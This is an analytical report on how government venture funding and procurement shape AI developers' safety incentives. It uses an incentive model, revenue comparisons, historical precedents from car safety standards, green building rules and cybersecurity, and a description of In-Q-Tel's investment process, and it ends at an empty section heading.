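# How government venture funding and procurement shape safety incentives at AI developers

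## How governments pay AI developers and how payment can change safety practice

Governments pay artificial intelligence (AI) developers mainly by investing in them and buying from them. US intelligence agencies invest in young technology companies through In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm. Some other governments own shares in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The US Department of Defense signed agreements with several frontier developers in 2025, and civilian agencies buy chatbots and coding tools much as they buy other software.

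Government money can change how carefully an AI developer works. An agency may refuse to buy an untested model, pay extra for fast delivery, or insist on uses that the developer's own policy forbids. Whether the money strengthens or weakens safety practice (anything a developer does to reduce harm from its models) depends on the terms and on how much the developer stands to gain or lose by them.

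### The channels

A grant pays for research that the government wants done, usually with no finished product at the end. The funding agency gets reports and, under US law, normally a licence to use any resulting inventions. It gets no stake in the firm and influences it mostly by choosing what to fund, which can include safety research.

A government that buys equity in a developer, directly or through a fund it controls, becomes a part-owner but does not necessarily gain control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft stock-market prospectus of the company that develops the Claude models, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the firm elects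 most of the board. A government that bought shares on those terms would decide very little. It could still negotiate information rights, which are contractual rights to see internal reports, often with a seat as a non-voting board observer. Strategic investors, which invest mainly to gain access to technology or influence over it, may want those rights more than the financial return.

Most public money moves through ordinary contracts. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) puts federal purchases from outside contractors at nearly $700 billion a year and describes the usual process. An agency identifies a need, issues a request for proposals and signs a contract with the winning bidder. If only one supplier can meet the need, the agency can buy from it without a competition, which is called a sole-source purchase. Either way, the agency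 gets a product and writes the requirements. Some requirements are eligibility conditions, which a supplier must meet to be considered, and others are evaluation factors, which are optional but improve a bidder's score.

Ordinary US federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Other transaction agreements fall outside most of its rules, and agencies use them to buy prototypes and new technology quickly. The two sides negotiate nearly all the terms, so the agency often has a say in a prototype's design, but protections that are standard in ordinary contracts are included only if someone asks for them. These agreements usually have a contract ceiling, the most the agency can pay, and actual payments may be far lower.

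Many agencies buy access to a model from a software reseller, a cloud provider or a contractor that has built the model into its own system, and never deal with the developer. The agency gets a working product quickly, on whatever terms the middleman has negotiated. It has no direct say over the developer unless the contract contains a flow-down clause, a term that a contractor must pass on to its own suppliers.

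### Four kinds of safety practice

Developers do several different things under the name of safety, and a buyer may want some of them and resent others.

- Testing and reliability work means finding out how a model fails and making it fail less often. It includes measuring error rates and hiring people to try to draw dangerous help out of the model before release.
- Safeguards built into the model include training it to refuse certain requests, and filters that block harmful output.
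- Restrictions on use are contract terms or published policies that forbid customers certain uses. They bind the customer and leave the model's abilities as they were.
- Security against theft or tampering protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, with or without its safeguards.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) groups risks into four categories: intentional misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security failures, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. The first three match the practices above fairly well. An agency that buys software for its own staff has little reason to pay for work on the fourth, because most of the people harmed would be outside the agency.

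A single buyer's terms can strengthen one safety practice while weakening another. The Pentagon requires suppliers to meet the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a three-level standard with compulsory checks. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) recommends this standard as a pattern for AI purchasing. The Pentagon has also demanded an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused, and that the uses at issue included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer that met both demands would have stronger security but weaker restrictions on use, so it makes little sense to combine the two into a single score.

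### A model of the developer's choice

Let s stand for the effort that a developer puts into one kind of safety practice. Suppose that it chooses s to make this sum as large as possible:

R(s) + p(s)G − q(s)L − c(s)

R(s) is commercial revenue, which may rise with s if customers care about it. p(s) is the chance of winning government business worth G, and q(s) is the chance of a government penalty that costs the developer L. c(s) is the cost of the effort, including salaries, computing power and delay.

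At the best level of s, a little more effort brings in exactly what it costs. If it brought in more, the developer would do more, and if less, it would cut back. With a prime for the rate at which each quantity changes as s rises, the first-order condition is:

R′(s) + p′(s)G − q′(s)L = c′(s)

This condition gives a maximum as long as the net gain from each further unit of effort keeps shrinking. The state's part of the condition is p′(s)G − q′(s)L. The developer makes more effort than its commercial customers alone would justify when this part is positive, and less effort when it is negative.

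G and L are each multiplied by a slope, so their size alone does not determine the incentive to test. If a developer would win a billion-dollar contract at any level of testing, p′ is zero and the contract gives it no reason to test more. A much smaller contract can matter if the award depends on the test results. For the same reason, an unconditional grant or share purchase has no effect, except when a start-up is short of cash. Such a start-up may be unable to afford safety work that would pay for itself later, so the money helps even without conditions.

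The signs of p′ and q′ depend on the safety practice. If an agency scores bidders on security, p′ is positive for security. If it excludes firms after a breach, more security lowers the chance of the penalty, so q′ is negative. Because the penalty term is subtracted, a negative q′ also adds to the payoff from security. The signs reverse for restrictions on use if a buyer insists on an "any lawful use" clause, which makes p′ negative, and also punishes refusal, which makes q′ positive. Both effects then lower s.

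Eligibility conditions and evaluation factors also create different incentives. With an eligibility condition, p jumps at the required level and stays flat above it. A developer just below that level has a strong reason to reach it, but one already above it has no reason to improve further and might save money by slipping back towards it. With an evaluation factor, p rises more gradually but keeps rising, so firms that are already good still gain by improving.

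This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. A developer's effort on built-in safeguards, s, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (every known safeguard). The effort costs 50s² million dollars, so the marginal cost is 100s million. Commercial customers reward safeguards in proportion to s, up to $60 million for full safeguards. One agency then offers business worth $100 million and scores bidders so that full safeguards add 20 percentage points to the chance of winning, compared with none. Another office of the same government dislikes models that refuse its requests, so full safeguards also add 2 percentage points to the chance that it imposes a penalty costing the developer $2 billion.

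| Who affects the choice (invented figures) | Gain per unit of s, $ million | Chosen s |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial customers only | 60 | 0.6 |
| Customers and the agency that rewards safeguards | 60 + 20 = 80 | 0.8 |
| Customers, that agency and the office that may impose a penalty | 60 + 20 − 40 = 40 | 0.4 |

The penalty is unlikely in every row of the table, but it still determines the outcome because 2% of $2 billion ($40 million) is twice 20% of $100 million ($20 million).

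Some developers have aims besides profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. One could add a term B(s) for what a developer values apart from money. A firm with a large B′(s) will keep up a practice that the state's terms discourage, but it gives up profit to do so, and the other terms in the model measure how much.

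### How large the money is

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers had ceilings of $200 million each, which averages at most $100 million a year over two years. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67.8 billion a year at that pace, according to a company filing cited in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). An agreement paying $100 million a year would equal about 0.15% of that annual revenue.

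Anthropic also publishes a "run rate", which was about $81 billion at the end of October. The company calculates it by adding 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times monthly subscription fees. One strong month inflates the result, so the quarterly accounts are the safer basis. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a smaller run rate, but the agreement's yearly value of $100 million is still only 0.2% of the figure in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). These annualized figures deserve some caution, because Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected a widely repeated number for OpenAI by about $20 billion, 200 times the yearly value of the agreement.

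The proportion was much larger a year earlier. Anthropic took in $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and $100 million was about 1.8% of a year's revenue at that rate. Commercial growth cut the agreement's share of revenue to a twelfth of that in one year, with no change in its terms. The payments are larger relative to profit. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Even if serving the agency cost nothing, government revenue of $25 million a quarter would equal 3% of that profit or 4% of that loss.

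At the price range in the November filing, Anthropic would be worth between $916 billion and $1.02 trillion, so $200 million would also buy only about 0.02% of its shares. The same sum would buy most start-ups outright. A government that wants influence through ownership therefore has to invest early or spend far more.

Penalties can be far larger than contracts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer that rejects a government's terms has a 10% chance of losing $2 billion in sales over the following year. The expected loss is $200 million, which is twice the most the agreement could pay per year on average and equal to its entire ceiling, which the agency may never spend. A year of the contract would be worth more than the expected loss only if the risk fell below 5%. A $2 billion loss is not an extreme assumption for a firm of this size, since it is about 3% of Anthropic's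 annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

L also includes business lost from private customers who are worried by a developer's dispute with the government. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protection, however the courts rule. No such loss is visible in Anthropic's total revenue so far. Revenue rose by almost 47% between the second and third quarters while the dispute went on, though it might have risen faster without the dispute.

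G is probably larger than the ceiling too, because a first agreement can lead to bigger ones and a developer may expect work for a defence ministry to reassure banks and hospitals. Nobody outside the firms knows how much they value these benefits. But the value would have to be very high to close a gap of this size, so if a developer changes its policy soon after signing a $200 million agreement, it is doubtful that the $200 million was the reason.

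### Paying for what an agency can measure

This section has so far considered one safety practice at a time. Developers divide limited staff, computing power and time before release among many tasks, so paying for one task can harm another that the contract does not mention. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

In their model, a principal (here, the agency) hires an agent (the developer) to do several tasks, some of which the principal can measure well and others badly or not at all. The agent minds only the total effort, so an hour spent on one task is an hour less for the rest, and the agent moves hours to whichever task pays most for an additional hour. If the contract pays only for measured output, the agent shifts time to the measured tasks and, in the extreme case, spends none on the others. For example, when teachers'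 pay depends on test scores, the scores may rise while teachers spend less time on curiosity or clear speech, which the tests don't measure.

They conclude that the best contract, among those that pay in proportion to measured output, has no performance bonus if the unmeasured task is essential, so that the whole job is worthless without it, and the agent will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage. This holds even if the agent is indifferent to risk, because a bonus for the measured task would draw effort away from the unmeasured one.

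An agency that buys an AI model can easily measure the delivery date, the price and the score on a capability test. It is much harder to measure whether safeguards will hold against a persistent attacker, or whether the developer would notice a model misbehaving during internal use. Vendors may refuse to share even basic data. Polsky and Doty describe an agency that was comparing translation software and asked a vendor how accurate its product was, only to be told that the figure was proprietary. Without such data, an agency ends up comparing products on what it can measure, such as price and delivery date.

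Under this theory, an agency can weaken the bonus for speed or pay for better measurement of the neglected task. Holmström and Milgrom also recommend assigning hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks to different people, which here is an argument for testers who do not work for the developer's sales or product teams.

The result applies to AI only to the extent that the tasks compete for time, staff or computing power. Some do not. Making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both the product and its safety, so a bonus for reliability raises both. But tasks can compete even at a company with $50 billion in revenue, because hiring more people does not add weeks before a fixed launch date, and experienced safety researchers and computing power are scarce. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power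 it had secured, then gave the team 1% to 2%. No government contract was involved, but safety research was a task that customers would not soon notice had been neglected.

### Proposals to use purchasing as a lever

Several writers want governments to use these incentives on purpose. Tomei and colleagues make the broadest case. They name insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence as market mechanisms that could govern AI alongside regulation, and they start from a formula for how a cautious buyer or investor values an uncertain return X:

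risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is how widely it varies, and λ is the buyer's dislike of that variation. In an invented example, a hospital expects $100 million of benefit from a model, with a spread of $40 million and a λ of 0.5, so the model is worth $80 million to it. If credible testing halves the spread, the value rises to $90 million, and the hospital should be willing to pay up to $10 million more for a tested model. This is a reason for R′(s) to be positive. But the formula covers only the buyer's own gains and losses, so it leaves out harm to third parties unless someone adds it, such as a court, an insurer or a government that buys with the public in mind.

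On purchasing, Tomei and colleagues point to the US military's annual budget of $916 billion and the changes that suppliers make to get a share of it. Their historical example is weaker. They credit strict procurement rules for the reliability of NASA's Apollo programme, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation they describe took effect in 1984, more than a decade after the last Moon landing, and they don't compare Apollo with a programme that had looser rules. Their example of investor pressure is BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when shareholders acted after the company had already lost more than half its market value. They concede that compliance is expensive, which keeps small firms out and may leave the state with fewer suppliers.

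Polsky and Doty add that technology companies do not want to build one product for California and another for Texas, so a large customer's requirement tends to end up in the version that all customers get. This is plausible for testing and security, but much less plausible for restrictions on use, since a developer can sell the same model to two customers under different contracts.

Arbel's proposal relies on rewards, partly because he sees little support in Washington for mandates. Under his "AI Safety Charter", firms that lead on safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He also wants tax credits for safety research, arguing that frontier developers do not lack money and that the purpose of a subsidy is to change where they assign their next team of engineers. He admits that safety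 work is hard to tell apart from capability work, since scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. But he argues that firms already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability and would gain little by presenting that work as safety research.

That answer addresses fraud but not the multitask problem. A developer could honestly pursue the certified measures while neglecting other aspects of safety, and buyers would still trust the certificate. Arbel writes that such incentives have "positive expected value, with little downside". That seems too optimistic until someone has measures that track safety rather than general ability.

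Brundage and colleagues try to supply the measurement. They want governments to require an independent audit before buying AI for high-stakes fields such as health and defence, and to state in advance the level of assurance, the risks to examine and the accreditation that auditors need. Of their four levels of assurance, they recommend the first as a baseline for frontier AI and the second, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The upper two are not yet feasible. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. This matters for purchasing, because an agency that inspects only the product it buys learns nothing about the rest. They also want government buyers to insist that frontier developers carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks, so that an insurer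 has its own reason to ask questions. (The paper's many contributors include staff of model-testing organizations and of an AI insurance company, who could expect more work if governments took the advice.)

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that procurement cannot influence every frontier developer. Some do not sell to government, and some hardly sell to anyone, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize external deployment. For such a firm, p(s)G is zero under any purchasing rules. The paper therefore treats procurement as a middle course between doing nothing and imposing a legal duty on all developers above some threshold.

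### What would count as evidence

These proposals and models do not establish whether any actual payment changed what a developer did. Three kinds of evidence would help show that one did.

For government money to change a safety practice, the terms of a contract, investment agreement or purchasing rule have to require, reward or forbid that practice, or at least pay for something that competes with it. A press release about "responsible AI" doesn't create such a term. Many agreements are partly or wholly secret, so outsiders have to rely on summaries from parties with an interest in how the terms are perceived.

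If a contract led a developer to change its practice, the change should have come after the developer learned of the terms. That can be well before the contract is signed, because firms prepare for bids months ahead. A developer that relaxed its usage policy in January and signed in June may still have been responding to the contract, and drafts or staff accounts from the months in between would help establish whether it was.

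The hardest evidence to get is a comparison with developers that were not exposed to the money. If a developer with a defence contract drops a restriction in the same quarter as three developers without one, the likelier cause is something common to all four, such as competition or a new law. The relevant measure is the difference between the change at the exposed firm and the change at the others over the same months. This is hard to measure because there are only a handful of frontier developers, most of the American ones sell to the government in some form, and those that do not are unusual in other ways. Firms with good security also win contracts that demand it, and firms with few restrictions on use have less to give up by signing, so contractors and non-contractors would differ at any given time even if contracts had changed nothing.

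Comparing practices within one firm partly avoids this problem. Suppose a contract requires better security and does not mention safeguards. If the contract is changing the developer's practices, security should improve after the developer learns of the terms, while safeguards should stay the same, or get worse if security work takes engineers away from them. If both improve together, the developer was probably becoming more careful for reasons unrelated to the contract.

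## Earlier purchasing standards for cars, buildings and cybersecurity

Proposals to improve AI through government purchasing depend on a standard written for one customer spreading to the rest of the market. Governments in the United States have already tried this approach with cars, buildings and computer security. The car standards date from the 1960s and the building rules from the 2000s, so enough time has passed to check how manufacturers and builders responded.

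### Safety features for federal cars

In the 1950s American carmakers thought that R′(s), the extra revenue from a little more safety, was close to zero. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) reports that Ford advertised a set of safety features in 1956, and that the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches when the model sold badly.

Congressional hearings that began the same year eventually led to *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which barred federal agencies from buying new passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, chose to require. Vehicles for combat and field training were exempt. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and carmakers then had a year and 90 days to comply.

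GSA's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) was published on 30 June 1965 and took effect on 28 September 1966, in time for the 1967 models. The GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 17 standards in the first set. By October 1966 there were 26, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1966). *Safety Legislation*, an Associated Press list of 26 provisions printed in a newspaper in July 1966, shows roughly what the standards covered, although the AP described the provisions as the likely basis of a law for all cars. They included stronger door latches and seat anchorages, collapsible steering columns, anchorages for seat belts, recessed instruments, twin-circuit brakes and safer tyres.

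The federal government was a small customer for carmakers. GAO's *Vehicle Warranties* (1977) put the federal fleet at about 425,000 commercial cars and trucks. If agencies had replaced a fleet of that size every five years, they would have bought 85,000 vehicles a year, less than 1% of the roughly 9 million cars sold in the United States in 1966. The replacement rate is a guess, and the fleet and sales figures are a decade apart, but even replacing the whole fleet in one year would have come to less than 5% of sales.

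Carmakers nevertheless put many of the features on every car. Time's *Autos* column reported that almost all 1967 models had dual brakes, collapsible steering columns, four-way flashers and extra padding as standard, a year before federal law required such features on cars sold to the public. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the Transportation Department, found that improved door latches and windscreen wipers were also on all cars before the general rules arrived.

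GSA probably deserves some of the credit, but carmakers faced pressure from several sources. In March 1965, before GSA had published anything, *Report From the Editor* (Lewis, 1965) reported that Chrysler would make rear seat belts standard from April and that Ford and American Motors would do so on their 1966 models. The belts added $15 to $23 to the price, and buyers could ask for a car without them. When General Motors (GM) made six optional safety features standard on its 1966 cars, Time described the decision as a response to demands from Congress. By then, about 30 states required front seat belts.

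The steering column is the best-documented case. Manufacturers had worked for more than eight years on columns that collapse at a controlled rate when the driver hits them, and GSA wrote a performance test for them. Regulators later rewrote GSA's standard as a rule for all cars. The rule limits the force on the chest of a test body to 2,500 pounds in an impact at 15 miles per hour. Bunch and Kubacki found that all GM cars and some Chryslers already met the rule when it was proposed, though Time's survey of the 1967 models suggests wider adoption. The rule applied to all cars from 1 January 1968, according to the federal road-safety agency (NHTSA 1981). Government purchasing did not produce this technology, and getting it into every car took a mandate.

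GSA's clearest contribution was to the text of the regulations that followed, but Congress passed the law behind them mostly because of a scandal. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the carmakers in November 1965, and GM hired private investigators to discredit him. According to Weingroff, GM's president apologized at a televised Senate hearing the following March, and the car-safety bill then passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 317 to 0. President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966, 19 days before GSA's standards took effect, so Congress acted before it could see whether the purchasing rule worked.

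The new act, *Public Law 89-563* (1966), left very little time for drafting. Congress wanted the first standards by 31 January 1967, "based upon existing safety standards", and GSA had a set ready. Of the 22 original passenger-car standards that Bunch and Kubacki list, 16 drew on GSA's, one of them in combination with an engineering society's standard. The industry accepted nearly all of the 22, partly because most were already on its cars, and it was cooler towards the later ones that regulators devised themselves. (That assessment of industry opinion comes from one consultant, who had spent years monitoring the standards for the manufacturers' association.)

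GAO studied crash records from North Carolina and New York and found 15% to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966–68 car models than in older ones, and 25% to 30% fewer in 1969 and 1970 models. It estimated that the improvements had saved about 28,000 lives by 1974. Carmakers achieved part of this gain before the general federal mandate, which came after the 1966 and 1967 models. But GAO assumed that safety equipment explained most of the change in injuries, and nobody can use these records to separate GSA's influence from that of the state laws, the hearings or Nader.

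GSA stopped setting stricter safety standards for its own cars once there were rules for all cars. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, urged GSA to "again undertake" advanced standards, so that regulators could learn from the government's experience with safer vehicles before extending the requirements to all cars.

### Green building rules in California

The car example has no comparison group, since every large carmaker faced the same pressures in the same years. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) has one. The study covers 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008, some of which required their own new public buildings to meet an environmental standard, nearly always LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design). A non-profit council runs LEED and awards points for features ranging from bicycle racks to cleaning up contaminated land.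 The rules in the main comparison placed no obligation on private developers, so any increase in private LEED projects would be a spillover.

Cities that adopt such rules tend to be richer and greener than others, and their developers might have built green anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore sorted cities into bands by population and by the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, and compared cities within the same band. They used the Prius share as a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. They excluded California's four largest cities, which had no suitable match. The remaining 26 cities with a rule and 180 without no longer differed significantly in income, education or support for environmental ballot measures.

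Cities with a rule had 2.1 more private LEED registrations for each year the rule had been in force. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30% increase, but they divide a yearly effect by the average city's total for the whole period (7.4), so it is not a yearly growth rate. An earlier version of the work produced a much larger estimate, which NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* summarizes as LEED spreading nearly twice as fast in the cities with rules.

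A second test compared the same cities before and after they adopted a rule. Private registrations grew faster afterwards, but the estimate was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers dropped the matching weights, so the result for the adopting cities is somewhat fragile.

The evidence from neighbouring cities is better. They had no rule of their own that officials might have adopted because local developers already liked green buildings. Simcoe and Toffel matched 80 of these cities with 291 others and found about 12% more private registrations in the neighbouring cities. Here the before-and-after comparison was significant too.

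They also tried to find out why the standard spread. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in cities with greener residents, but it wasn't. If the rules had worked by lowering suppliers' prices, the effect should have been smaller in large cities, which already had plenty of competition, but it wasn't.

The remaining explanation is a coordination problem. Architects and contractors did not want to train in LEED until developers asked for it, and developers did not want to commit to it until enough people were trained. A city's own building programme gave the professionals a reason to train. About nine more professionals a year earned LEED accreditation in cities with a rule than in the comparison cities, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Architects also work across city boundaries, which would explain the effect on neighbouring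 cities.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the finding to markets where government buys little, the private benefits are small or the standard is already mature. In the market they studied, governments account for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair, LEED buildings rent for more, and the standard was new and growing at the time. They also did not measure environmental performance. LEED scores a building mainly on its design, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run was mixed.

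### Cybersecurity and accessible technology

Cybersecurity resembles AI more than cars or buildings do, because the buyer usually cannot see a product's weaknesses. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes how two federal programmes began as advice and became conditions for selling to the government.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 as White House budget office guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. It set a common security baseline so that each agency did not have to repeat the same analysis. The guidance did not have the force of a statute, but agencies came to rely on it, and approval quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Vendors had been complying for more than a decade when Congress put the programme into law in 2022.

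The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) goes back to a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. At first contractors largely declared their own compliance with the security rules that followed, which gave a firm that exaggerated its security a cost advantage over one that had paid to meet the rules. CMMC sets a required level for each contract that involves protected information and uses outside assessors for much of the more sensitive work. The Pentagon published the first version in 2020. Contractors objected, and Tillipman writes that their resistance narrowed the scheme and slowed its introduction for years. The Pentagon now enforces it through a standard contract clause.

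Self-declaration carries some legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, the government can sue a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and a false statement about compliance can count as one. Tillipman points out that a main contractor may be liable if a supplier's failure makes the contractor's own certification untrue. The contractor therefore has a reason to pass security requirements down to its suppliers even if its contract doesn't require it to. But a lawsuit depends on somebody discovering the falsehood, and by then an intruder may have taken the data.

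Tillipman's history describes how rules become stricter. It shows that a determined buyer can make almost all of its suppliers go through a process, but not whether those suppliers became harder to break into or whether their other customers benefited.

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, makes the stronger claim that the government's size as a customer turned the federal cybersecurity framework into the "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide. Its source is a summary of comments sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that wrote the framework. Commenters are probably more attached to the framework than the average firm, so the summary is good evidence that the framework is widely used but weaker evidence that purchasing was the cause.

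CSET is more useful on what went wrong with earlier standards. Officials struggled to match the burden of compliance to the risk, to decide when to check a supplier's claims rather than trust them, and to prepare staff to oversee the rules. For AI, CSET recommends sorting systems by risk and reserving compliance audits, which are expensive, for the systems that need them. Outside auditors would supply the skills that agencies lack, but the government would make the final decision. CSET also recommends training purchasing staff and adding contract terms that require suppliers to report incidents.

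Accessibility is the clearest example of a federal purchasing requirement that reached ordinary customers. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy computer products that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how their products met the requirement, and other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents. According to Tillipman, accessibility spread because vendors found it cheaper to build it into a single product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, though she does not quantify the effect.

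### Whether AI models meet the same conditions

All of these standards gave suppliers a specific requirement to meet, such as a force in pounds or a number of points. Regulators had trouble when they could not be this specific. For example, a 1970 proposal to tighten the steering-column rule failed after manufacturers objected, among other things, that nobody could accurately measure the area of impact in a moving test.

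Among AI safety practices, security comes closest to this precision. An assessor can check who has access to a model's weights and whether the developer keeps a record of each copy. Some reliability work also qualifies, because an agency can set a maximum error rate for a defined job such as translating a benefits form. Built-in safeguards are much harder to specify as precisely. A model that refuses every harmful request on a published list may still comply when a request is reworded, so a score on the list is only a proxy for how well the safeguards work, as LEED points are for energy use. Rewarding the proxy can draw effort away from unmeasured work, as in Holmström and Milgrom's theory.

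GSA's timetable would also be a problem for AI. GSA had a year to write its standards and carmakers had another 15 months to meet them, which suited a product that changed once a year. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a test written on that timetable would apply mostly to models developed after the test was written. Requirements for the company, such as how it controls access to weights or who must approve a release, would go out of date more slowly than requirements for a particular model.

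GSA's purchasing, at 1% of the car market, does not seem to fully explain the changes in the other 99%, because carmakers also expected legislation and many of the features were cheap. A small buyer can also have trouble finding sellers. Walberg (1968) reported that GSA was considering smaller cars, and possibly foreign ones, partly because too few firms would bid under its legal price limit of $1,500 a car.

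A Pentagon agreement is probably a smaller share of Anthropic's revenue than federal purchases were of car sales. Payments of that size could plausibly spread a cheap safety measure, or one that developers think a law will soon require anyway. They seem unlikely to lead a developer to adopt an expensive measure for all of its customers.

Whether one version is cheaper than two depends on which part of the system the safety measure is in. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, so developers have a strong reason to sell the same underlying model to everyone, and improvements from training will tend to reach all customers. But a developer can change filters and restrictions on use for one customer without retraining the model. A government that demanded stronger filters might therefore get them only for itself, and one that demanded fewer restrictions would not necessarily weaken the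 rules for anyone else.

Cloud computing already works partly this way. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for US government customers, so some of the security that agencies pay for protects only those regions. Tillipman thinks federal policy on public-sector and commercial AI is moving "in opposite directions", which would make separate versions more attractive. But a separate government version would do little to secure model weights, because a thief who copies the weights from a developer's commercial servers has much the same model, however well the government's copy is guarded.

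Someone also has to check that a product meets the standard. A purchasing officer can see whether a car has seat belts, and a laboratory can crash-test it. Tillipman writes that agencies generally lack the expertise and test environments to judge a frontier model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and she expects them to rely on a central government assessment, much as they rely on FedRAMP. As CMMC showed, moving from self-declaration to outside checks can take a long time when the firms being checked object.

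The Californian study is somewhat encouraging, though its lesson applies more to auditors than to models. Simcoe and Toffel estimated that each additional private LEED project led about three more local professionals to seek accreditation, and that more accredited professionals led in turn to more projects. In AI, the shortage of qualified auditors and the low demand for audits may similarly reinforce each other. If agencies required the independent audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditing firms could hire and train people before private demand existed, and banks or hospitals could then use the same firms. Simcoe and Toffel also warn of locking a market into a standard that its own industry designed to head off stricter regulation. LEED spread while the evidence on its energy savings was still mixed, and an AI audit that checked little more than paperwork could spread just as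 easily.

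## In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment firm

The federal standards for cars and cloud services applied to companies that already sold products to plenty of other customers. In-Q-Tel usually deals with much younger companies, which may well change their products to suit one customer.

### Founding and funding

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in February 1999 because the agency was falling behind commercial information technology. Reinert's critical legal study of the firm, *In-Q-Tel* (2013), traces the idea to Ruth David, then head of the CIA's science and technology directorate, who wanted to move some of the agency's research to the private sector. Silicon Valley's young engineers had little interest in working for the CIA, and CIA officials thought government was too slow to attract them. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin, founded the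 firm at the CIA's request, and Gilman Louie, a video game developer, became its chief executive.

In-Q-Tel, which now often calls itself IQT, has the tax status of a charity and, according to IQT's *our history*, is neither a government body nor part of the CIA. But it works only for governments and depends on them for money. It got its first CIA contract a month after its founding and receives new public funds every year. Reinert, citing a 2005 newspaper report, puts the money for investments at about $37 million a year, while German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, puts it at around $100 million now. More than a dozen US agencies use the firm. In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, described an international fund that the US, British and Australian governments jointly finance in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology,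 U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*.

### From an agency's problem to an investment

In-Q-Tel staff explained their process at a conference session for the US Navy, transcribed in AFCEA International's *DON IT CTO Tech Track* (2025). Each year an agency commits money and sends the CIA a list of technical problems, which can range from five or ten to hundreds. In-Q-Tel employees with security clearances discuss the secret details with the agency, then give companies an unclassified version of the problem.

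In-Q-Tel meets more than 1,000 companies a year, writes up about 130 as promising and makes about 70 investments. Around 40 of these are equity-only investments of $250,000 to $500,000 each, which it funds from its own proceeds, including profits on earlier investments. These let it monitor companies that are not ready for a government customer.

The other 30 or so include a "work program", a contract that pays a company to adapt its product for an agency. These deals cost between $500,000 and $3 million, which the agencies pay, often jointly. Most of the money goes on engineering. Reinert reports that only 15% to 20% buys equity, so in a $2 million deal the company would get $300,000 to $400,000 for shares and the rest for licences and development.

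Under a work program, the company delivers its existing product within about a month so that users can try it. A first modified version follows after 6 to 12 months, and a final one after 12 to 18. An In-Q-Tel engineer checks each delivery against the contract before the agency receives it. The agency then has a year of support, during which it can keep testing and decide whether to buy directly from the company.

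Sofar Ocean, which makes low-cost ocean sensors, went through both stages. In-Q-Tel bought equity in July 2022 and arranged a work program for a Navy customer in December 2023. The work began in early February 2024. When users later tried the existing buoy, they asked for instructions in pictures and complained about a separate box that would be awkward to handle at night. The company delivered a buoy with a first set of changes within six months of starting work.

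### What In-Q-Tel's rights could do for safety

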